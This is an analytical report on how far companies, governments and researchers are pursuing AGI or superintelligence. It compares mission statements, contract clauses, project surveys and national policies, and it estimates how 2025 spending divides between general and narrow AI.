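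OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that they wanted to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity. The company adopted AGI as its mission in its charter of April 2018, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the company as "all-in on AGI". The charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page from about 2024, defines it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet only the first definition if it did most paid work reliably but without imagination, or only the second if it was brilliant but needed constant supervision.

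Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the term is imprecise and too closely associated with science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", meaning a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work by itself for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This standard is higher than most definitions of AGI, so Anthropic may be aiming for a more capable system than companies that say they are building AGI.

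Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, also aimed for superintelligence rather than AGI when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company planned to release nothing until it had a safe superintelligence, which made its mission unusually easy to check. In November 2025, Sutskever said he saw reasons to release something earlier.

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2024 that Meta would try to build general intelligence. He argued that Meta needed it to build the assistants and other products it wanted, but told The Verge that he had no one-sentence definition of it. In June 2025 he created Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later he described its goal as an assistant that would help each person reach their own goals, create things and be a better friend. He had replaced "general intelligence" with the more ambitious term "superintelligence", but what he described still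 sounded like a consumer product. He had also become more cautious about releasing the models openly.

Microsoft uses "superintelligence" even more narrowly. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who leads Microsoft's superintelligence team, said its "humanist" superintelligence would work within limits and tend towards specific domains, with medical diagnosis as an early example. A program that diagnosed illness better than any doctor but did nothing else would be superhuman narrow AI, like AlphaFold.

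Amazon has had an AGI team since 2023, which builds the Nova models and works on the Alexa assistant. In December 2024 the company added a laboratory in San Francisco for agents that use computers. David Luan, who led the laboratory, defined AGI as a model that could help a person do anything they do on a computer. His definition describes a general system meant as a tool for office work. Amazon's company-wide mission does not mention AGI or AI.

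The mission of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is to understand the universe, and at its launch Musk said that the way to do this was to build a "good AGI". In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said in interviews that AGI is the company's goal. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told investors in February 2025 that pursuing AGI was the company's first goal in AI. That September he said AGI was certain to be achieved but was only a first step towards the final aim, artificial superintelligence.

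### A company that changed its words

OpenAI has kept the same mission but changed its vocabulary. Its 2018 charter uses "AGI" twelve times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which chief executive Sam Altman published on 26 April 2026, uses the term twice, although it is more than twice as long. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the change as a shift away from AGI and towards the question of who will hold power.

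The shift in emphasis is real, but Altman repeated the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and wrote that OpenAI wanted to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. In June OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with the same mission. Altman also presented the company's work as continuous, defending its purchases of computing power and describing its practice of releasing models in stages as a long-held strategy. Measuring OpenAI's interest in AGI by counting the word would show a fall of five-sixths, with no matching change in what the company was doing.

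Altman's principles also omit a promise from OpenAI's charter, which may matter more than the missing acronyms. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The principles refer only to periods when OpenAI may need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Altman did not explicitly withdraw the promise, which had always left OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualified.

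### How many projects aim at AGI?

Mission statements from ten well-known companies leave out most of the organisations that might be pursuing AGI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to find them all in two surveys. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72.

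Most of this apparent 60% growth in three years came from better searching. For the first survey, Baum used technical reviews, the AGI journal and conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches. For the second, the team added reader suggestions, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code). They then used the wider search to recount the projects active in 2017.

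| | Active in 2017, first survey | Active in 2017, recounted | Active in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |

Of the 70 projects in the recount, 57 were still active in 2020 and 13 had stopped. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found 15 new ones, bringing the total to 72, a rise of about 3%. This comparison slightly understates the growth, because by 2020 the team could find projects that had started quietly before 2018 and gone public later, but could not yet find projects that were still quiet in 2020.

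To qualify, a project had to describe itself as working on AGI, or do research towards something that people consider AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to have published some visible update within three years, such as a paper or a blog post. The update did not have to show progress, and a project that closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many other projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed little other sign of working on it, and listed them separately from the 72. That there were so many is a good reason to distrust a mission statement without other evidence.

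The survey's most consequential rule excluded projects that worked only on deep learning unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, underlies nearly all general-purpose models. Fitzgerald and colleagues explained that there were too many such projects to examine individually, and that including them all would have dominated the results. The rule was practical, but it made the count depend on how projects described their goals in the part of the field that would soon matter most. A similar survey today that applied the rule strictly could exclude Anthropic, which avoids the term, and include Amazon's AGI department.

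Counting projects also gives a tiny start-up the same weight as DeepMind, although the largest of the 72 projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest, and the other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were Swiss-based academic efforts to simulate brains. OpenAI trained GPT-3 between 2017 and 2020 without adding a project to the list. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the number of self-declared AGI projects barely changed in that period, but they provide little evidence about the amount of work.

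About half of the 72 projects belonged to private companies, and the recount showed a small shift from universities to companies. More than half of the projects had the stated aim of benefiting humanity. Few companies mentioned profit, though Fitzgerald and colleagues assumed that many sought it. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey since.

### When AGI was in the contract

Some companies have reasons to exaggerate their interest in AGI, but fear of public alarm or regulatory attention can also lead a company to keep quiet about a real effort. A commitment that would put a company at a disadvantage is harder to explain as publicity. For several years, the agreements between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor, contained such a commitment.

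When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the companies agreed that its licence would cover only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to the systems that followed. These terms protected OpenAI's mission. Microsoft's reasons for accepting them are less clear. It may have thought AGI was too distant to matter, or that the earlier technology was worth the price by itself.

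The definition in OpenAI's charter would be difficult for a court to apply, because people could argue for years about what "most economically valuable work" includes. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most its early investors were entitled to receive. This is a poor measure of generality, because a narrow system that discovered several very profitable drugs might pass. Competition might also keep the price of a system so low that it failed the test even if it was as capable as a person at every task.

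The companies replaced these terms on 28 October 2025. Under the new terms, if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including those that came after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

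The new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Nine days later, Microsoft announced its superintelligence team, and Suleyman said the earlier contract had prevented the company from pursuing AGI independently. Microsoft's earlier silence about AGI was therefore weak evidence that it wasn't interested.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again and stopped tying the payments to AGI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technical progress. Microsoft's licence would still last until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

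The companies could have removed the clause because they took AGI either less or more seriously, so its removal does not show that either had given up on AGI. A vague event is a bad trigger for payments worth billions of dollars, and it causes more trouble as one side gets closer to being able to claim it. The clause's existence is better evidence than its removal, since it shows that OpenAI wanted legal protection for its mission long before ChatGPT made the company famous.

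### Reorganisations and roadmaps

Moving senior people is another sign of commitment, though companies do it for many reasons at once. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, described this as formalising his shift from daily management towards AGI. According to 9to5Google (2026), Hassabis would work with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on "strategic and global AGI matters" and continue to run Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company.

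This could mean that Google considers AGI important enough to have one of its most prominent scientists work on it. It could also mean that Google wanted someone else to run the division that makes its products, and gave the founder a dignified role. Both could be true. The change is good evidence that AGI is represented in Google's senior management, but not that more Google researchers are working on it.

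Meta's reorganisation in 2025 was more disruptive. Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, as chief AI officer, and recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with exceptionally large pay offers. The effort was clearly serious and aimed at better general-purpose models, but Meta had fallen behind its competitors and needed to catch up whether or not it believed in superintelligence. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from the new unit, mostly outside the small team Wang had assembled.

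Published research plans can be more specific. In its 2023 grid, Google DeepMind rated the leading language models of the time, including Google's own, at only the lowest level of AGI. When the company proposed its ten cognitive faculties in 2026, Google also announced a competition for outside researchers to build tests of them. A company that used AGI only as a slogan would have little reason to help others find its models' weaknesses. In April 2025, Google DeepMind also published a 145-page plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Such work takes many researchers' time, and much of it would be useless if the company expected to build only narrow systems.

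Alibaba's roadmap is much less demanding. Wu described three stages on the way to superintelligence: learning from human knowledge, acting in the world to assist people, and improving itself by learning from the world directly. He gave no test for when each stage ends. Almost any progress would fit the plan, so it commits Alibaba to little beyond continuing to build more capable models.

### The DeepMind Institute

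Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute on 16 September 2026 to publish research and debate about AGI. Its directors are Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. Legg, now Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist, is also managing editor. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that the first publications covered economic policy for AGI, the transparency of models' reasoning, global access and human flourishing.

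The DeepMind Institute's directors define AGI in their launch essay as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. They acknowledge that current systems fail at some basic tasks but expect the gaps to close soon. Requiring all of these capabilities makes this definition much stricter than the 2023 grid's, which uses "AGI" even for systems roughly equal to an unskilled person. A system that could do nearly everything but could not learn a new skill from experience would not count as AGI under the Institute's definition.

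Legg has used a graduated scale. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he defines "minimal AGI" as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI", which he expected three to six years later, covers the whole range of human thinking, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. The Institute's definition is closer to full AGI and to the definition used by Hassabis, who said in February that his had never changed (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). Legg told the Financial Times at the launch that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, but a company with a looser definition could already have announced it.

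The Institute publishes essays, not AI systems, and says its authors do not speak for Google. It therefore adds little evidence of work on general AI, but it is stronger evidence that some of Google's most senior people expect AGI soon enough to want its consequences debated publicly.

### Governments before 2020

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project to build AGI in 2020. Only nine of the 72 projects they surveyed had identifiable military connections, mostly funding for basic research. The nearest thing to a government bet on general AI was the European Commission's large-scale support for the Human Brain Project, given partly in the hope that a computer simulation of the brain would revive the European economy. They counted brain simulation as a type of AGI, though many of the project's scientists were more interested in understanding the brain than in replacing it.

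Governments had begun to publish national AI strategies by then, but Fitzgerald and colleagues judged that these referred mainly to narrow AI. They noted that organisers of AI events for the Obama White House had avoided associating themselves with AGI.

### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. Its best-known goal was for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan lists mathematical models and theories of "data-driven general AI" among many basic research topics, which also include reasoning, machine vision and brain-like computing. Most of the rest concerns industry, public services, defence and the training of specialists.

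The plan includes research on general AI, but general AI is not its main objective, so two very different interpretations are each partly right. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw a strategy for narrow AI, while the CSET researchers who collected 850 Chinese papers saw general AI as one of the plan's real aims.

General AI became more prominent in Chinese policy after ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing it, and the next month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Beijing's measures dealt largely with computing power, training data and large models, so "general-purpose AI" is often the safer translation. Translating every use as "AGI" would overstate the government's interest in matching human intelligence.

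The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has a clearer aim. Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who had spent 18 years at the University of California, Los Angeles, founded it in 2020 with support from the city of Beijing and its two leading universities. Zhu doubts that language models alone can lead to AGI and wants systems that need little data and set their own tasks. In January 2024 the institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated small child who tidies a virtual home without instructions, straightening a crooked picture and fetching a stool to reach it. The demonstration resembles the virtual preschool in the 2012 AGI roadmap more than a chatbot.

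The institute is a clear case of public funding for general AI, but it does not represent Chinese policy as a whole. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The plan set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. General-purpose models far below human level, or many narrow products, could meet those targets.

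### The American proposal for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made AGI the subject of its first recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would offer multi-year contracts to AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department would give its highest priority to the supplies the programme needed.

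The commission's definition of AGI combined two standards. The first, being as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains, describes human-level AI. The second, that AGI would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", describes superintelligence. A programme with a definition like this would have no clear endpoint, unlike the original project, whose goal was a working bomb.

Supporters of the proposal thought AGI would bring a decisive military and economic advantage, which the United States could not let China gain first. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission gave little evidence of a comparable Chinese programme. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme would alarm China and could provoke sabotage. The dispute depends heavily on whether China is racing to build AGI.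 China's "AI Plus" plan suggests that its government has given higher priority to the adoption of AI.

The recommendation is strong evidence that AGI had become a respectable subject in Washington, which it was not under Obama. But the commission cannot spend the money or direct the agencies, so its recommendation does little to show that the government aims to build AGI.

President Trump's November 2025 order creating the Genesis Mission also called it comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but for a different purpose. The mission was to combine the efforts of government, technology companies and universities to turn federal data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*). General-purpose models may be useful for that, but narrow ones such as AlphaFold are too.

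### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and published an "Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, point out that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, because that is Trump's preferred name for the technology. An executive order made the new name official across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

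On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump said the Force would coordinate federal efforts so that the United States leads in AI, although its name alone might suggest the Manhattan Project that the commission had wanted. He did not explain its powers (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Its first job was to put the Accord into practice, and Clayton could allow the industry to set up its own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

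The Force's actions so far have been about oversight, and none of them commits the government to building superintelligence, or even AGI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December it had given developers of the most advanced models until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors.

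The renaming could also mislead anyone who measures interest by counting words. If agencies follow the order, a federal notice about software that sorts tax forms could refer to "super intelligence". A search of government documents would then appear to show a surge of interest from the autumn of 2026, even if every agency kept using the same narrow systems.

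## How much money goes to general rather than narrow AI?

Between about $1 billion and $230 billion went into general AI in 2025, depending on what one counts. The lower figure covers a single company that worked only on general AI. The higher figure includes nearly all spending by the leading American labs, plus Google's and Meta's spending on data centres for any purpose. The range is wide because companies build general-purpose models to sell and, in many cases, also to reach AGI, so a single payment can serve both purposes.

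### One bill, two purposes

Suppose a data centre answers customers' questions during the day and trains a new model at night. The model will go on sale in six months, and its developers also regard it as a step towards AGI. Even from a perfect record of what every chip did, nobody could work out how much of the electricity bill went on AGI. Accountants call this a joint cost, meaning a single expense that yields more than one product, such as the feed for a sheep raised for both wool and meat.

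Outsiders can't reliably separate even spending on developing models from spending on serving customers. Anthropic published its accounts in the autumn of 2026, before its initial public offering, but the computing expense in them covers more than serving customers, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic as saying it needs computing power to "develop, train, improve, and deploy frontier models". The company has also built software that assigns all this work to different chips across its suppliers.

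Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, point out that Anthropic did not report how many tokens (the small pieces of text by which it bills most customers) its models processed, or what each token cost to process. An outsider with both numbers could multiply them to get the cost of serving customers, subtract that from the compute total, and treat the rest as development spending.

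OpenAI's accounts for 2025 list research and development separately. The accounts leaked in June 2026, and Zitron published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* after the Financial Times had verified them. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on the direct costs of its sales. But its research and development includes making ChatGPT cheaper to run as well as training more capable models, so the $19.2 billion is not a budget for AGI.

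Epoch AI tried another approach, comparing OpenAI's revenue from all its products between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, with the cost of running them. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the compute for serving users cost about $4 billion. To estimate the compute cost, Epoch AI had to assume that OpenAI's spending on such compute was spread over the year in the same proportions as its revenue.

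Any rule for dividing a joint cost is partly arbitrary. Dividing it by revenue would assign nothing to AGI, which nobody can buy yet, while dividing it by the company's mission would assign nothing to the products, since they exist to pay for the research. Anthropic's plans make the division even harder, because its commercial plan and research aim may be the same project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic expects to need to keep up with its rivals.

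### From $7,500 to $122 billion

The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 in 1955 and received $7,500. Cyc and Japan's Fifth Generation project later cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the projects that revived the goal of general AI after 2000 again started with small sums. Peter Thiel's venture fund reportedly put £1.4 million into DeepMind initially. Vicarious, a start-up that wanted to learn from the brain, raised $40 million in 2014. The largest public sum went to the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013. Its funding was initially discussed as €1 billion over ten years, but it received about €600 million.

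In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for a reported £400 million, giving the company a much richer sponsor. In 2019 DeepMind lost £477 million, and its parent company wrote off a £1.1 billion debt. DeepMind's revenue that year, £266 million, came from other companies in the same group. Because this was an internal price, outsiders could not tell whether Google was paying for useful software or subsidising research.

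OpenAI's founders announced pledges of $1 billion in December 2015. The company has since said that the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, so about an eighth of the pledged money seems to have arrived as donations. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and reportedly another $10 billion starting in January 2023.

The figures for Anthropic's private funding since then are from Sacra, those for OpenAI's 2026 round are from Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*, and those for the share sale are from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

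| Date | Company | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Anthropic | $124 million |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (IPO) | $81.3 billion |

Anthropic's round of May 2026 was more than 500 times as large as its first one, five years earlier.

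SpaceX raised $75 billion in its IPO in June 2026, after merging with xAI, but it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. According to the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz's breakdown of its 2025 results, the AI division, which includes the social network X, brought in 17% of revenue but accounted for $12.7 billion of the company's $20.7 billion in capital spending, or 61%. Splitting the IPO money in proportion to revenue would assign about $13 billion to AI, and splitting it in proportion to capital spending would assign about $46 billion.

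### What the labs earn and spend

According to its amended filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion between January and September of that year, compared with $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025.

| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

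Strauss and O'Reilly attribute the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations with shares.

Anthropic's net result was far worse, a loss of $104 billion over the nine months. About $94 billion of that was a non-cash charge for the rising value of shares it owed to investors who had lent it money. OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 also included a large accounting charge, and its operating loss was $20.9 billion. Treating a lab's net loss as its research spending could therefore be wrong by tens of billions of dollars.

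Comparing revenue with operating costs is more useful. Anthropic spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and earned $33.2 billion, so its customers covered about 96% of its costs. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and earned $13.1 billion, so its customers covered 38%. Investors covered the rest, which shows that they expected much more from future models than from the ones then on sale. It doesn't show that they expected AGI, since investors also fund ordinary projects, such as railways, before those projects earn anything.

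Commitments are larger than spending and easier to misread. Forlini put Anthropic's commitments at between $542 billion and $567 billion when the company first filed in October. A week later the total was about $895 billion, according to Sacra, including short-term commitments and leases that had not begun. Only $69.8 billion of this, or 8%, falls due in the year from September 2026, and some payments run to 2045. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay even if its customers leave.

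Most of the buildings and chips belong to bigger companies. Amazon reported about $131 billion of capital spending in 2025, Alphabet about $91 billion and Meta about $72 billion. These sums include Amazon's warehouses and the computers behind Google Search and Instagram. The growth continued in 2026, when Google announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI building programme, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A new data centre can run a general-purpose model, recommend videos or forecast the weather, and its owner can shift capacity between these uses without disclosing it.

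### Start-ups with no product

Most of these problems don't arise with Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded only to build superintelligence. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It had no customers, so none of the money could have been for improving an existing product.

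Even so, investors could have considered the price fair while thinking the company was very likely to fail. Anthropic was worth $965 billion at its May 2026 round, and a one-in-thirty chance of reaching that value would be worth about $32 billion, ignoring the wait and the shares that later investors would receive.

Investors may also have been paying for the staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and, when it could not, hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross. If a start-up fails to build superintelligence, a larger lab may still pay a great deal for a few dozen respected researchers. Alphabet had another reason to invest because it supplies Safe Superintelligence with chips.

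Other start-ups have raised similar sums before selling anything, though with less specific aims. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in mid-2025 and released its first product, a tool for fine-tuning models, that October. AMI Labs, which the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop systems that learn how the physical world works. By comparison, GoodAI started in 2014 with about $10 million.

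### Applied AI and public research

Investors put about $202 billion into private AI companies worldwide in 2025, according to the company database Crunchbase. About $80 billion, or 40%, went to developers of general-purpose models. The rest went to applied AI companies, chip designers, robot makers and others. In the first five months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, more than all private AI companies raised in 2025.

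A typical applied AI company raises far less. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) lists the deals announced around 17 June 2026. Six of the startups sold AI products or security for businesses that use AI, and together they raised $166 million. Their products included a drug-discovery system and software for designing machine parts. Anthropic's round three weeks earlier was nearly 400 times their combined total. One day's deals are a tiny sample, but the gap is so large that choosing a different day would not close it.

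Narrow AI can still attract billions of dollars when the market is large enough. Waymo, whose software only drives cars, raised $16 billion in February 2026. SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a programming tool, in the same week as the six smaller deals.

Cursor also shows why it is hard to divide investment between general and narrow AI. It sells a tool for one kind of work, but Sacra reports that it built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, pays frontier labs for the models inside its product, and in 2026 it moved much of that spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. An investor who puts $10 million into a company like Spellbook is funding a narrow product, but a good part of the money may help fund a lab's next general model. A total that includes both the investment in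 Spellbook and OpenAI's revenue counts that part twice.

Public research grants are small compared with company spending. The National Science Foundation, the main American funder of university computer science, says it spends more than $700 million a year on AI of all kinds. OpenAI's research and development budget in 2025 was about 27 times as large. In the 1960s, when the Pentagon paid for much of AI research, a change of policy in Washington could redirect the field. University groups that want to study general-purpose models now usually have to use ones that companies have trained. Grants are a better guide to what academics and officials consider worth studying than to the total effort.

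### A lower and an upper bound for 2025

We can get a lower bound by counting only organisations that work solely on general AI. Safe Superintelligence is the only large one. It does not publish accounts, but if the $3 billion it had raised by April 2025 was meant to last three years, it spent about $1 billion a year. The true figure could be well below that, because the company had only about 50 employees and we do not know how much compute it used. Small AGI projects would add perhaps tens of millions of dollars.

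For an upper bound, we can count everything the frontier labs spent. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion. Anthropic's have to be estimated from its filings. It spent $4.4 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2025, which is $5.8 billion a year at the same rate. Compute made up 54.5% of its operating costs in the same months of 2026, and if the proportion was similar in 2025, its total costs were:

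5.84 ÷ 0.545 ≈ $10.7 billion

SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $3.2 billion and an operating loss of twice that, so its operating costs were about $9.6 billion. Adding its capital spending of $12.7 billion gives $22.3 billion.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to larger companies that do not publish separate accounts for them. The most generous estimate counts all of the parent companies' capital spending.

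| Spending in 2025 | $ billion | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (lower bound) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 34.0 | 35.0 |
| Anthropic | 10.7 | 45.7 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 22.3 | 68.0 |
| Alphabet's and Meta's capital spending (upper bound) | 163.6 | 231.6 |

The upper bound counts some money twice. For example, Anthropic rents computers from Google, so Google's purchase of a chip and Anthropic's rent for it can both be counted. SpaceX's operating costs probably include depreciation on equipment that is also counted as capital spending. However, the total leaves out Chinese labs and the salaries of researchers at Google and Meta. It includes spending on data centres for advertising, video and search, which probably exceeds the amount left out, but nobody can be sure without separate accounts.

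More precise accounts would narrow the range only partly, because the two bounds measure different things. The lower bound counts only money that must have been for building AI at or beyond human level. The $68 billion figure, which excludes Google and Meta, is a fair measure of spending on general systems, since apart from spending on the social network X, nearly all of it went to developing, running or selling general-purpose models. Replacing OpenAI's total costs with its research and development costs alone would reduce the figure to about $53 billion. Either way, spending on general systems was at least fifty times the spending that was unmistakably for AGI or superintelligence.

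### When investors change their minds

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic nevertheless completed its record IPO during the decline. Its shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That implies an offer price of about $83, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected two days earlier (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). Share prices would therefore suggest that interest in AI was collapsing in November, even though the amount of money raised was a record.

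The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published a week after the IPO, describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. The Bank warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread.

Circular financing also makes funding a less reliable indicator. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also sell it compute and buy its models. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on renting that company's computers. The lab reports $10 billion of funding and $10 billion of spending, and the cloud company reports $10 billion of sales. The lab has received computing power, but no money has entered the industry from outside.

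Much of the outside money is now debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put the same companies' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes leases, guarantees and promised purchases as well as debt, so it is not a total of money spent. People who lend to Google mainly want to know whether Google can repay them. Its advertising profits make that likely whether or not it ever builds AGI, so the growth in bonds is weak evidence of lenders' interest in general AI.

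Investors fund AI when they expect a profit, so funding can fall while researchers still aim for human-level AI. When the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, Laird and his colleagues went on developing Soar. Investors might also finance general-purpose models for decades after everyone had stopped trying to match human intelligence, if the models became a dependable but dull business, like electricity supply.

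A loss of investor confidence would affect some labs more than others. OpenAI ended 2025 with about $25 billion in cash, enough for roughly 14 months at that year's rate of loss, and Cape Fear Advisors cite projections that it would use up $57 billion to $63 billion in 2027. To cover that, it would need new investors or much higher revenue. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before its IPO, and its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. It could continue for some time if investors lost interest, unless it also lost customers.

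Anthropic's shareholders would also find it difficult to change the company's aim. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses four of its seven directors. Shareholders who stopped believing in advanced AI could sell their shares and make it harder for Anthropic to raise more money, but they could not vote to narrow its business.

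## Do AI researchers share the aim?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys take AGI seriously, but far fewer want it to be the field's priority. In 2024, about half of a large sample agreed that AGI was inevitable. In a smaller survey published the next year, only 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly over designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Most respondents also doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI, but AI's progress since then has removed some of the main reasons to doubt it.

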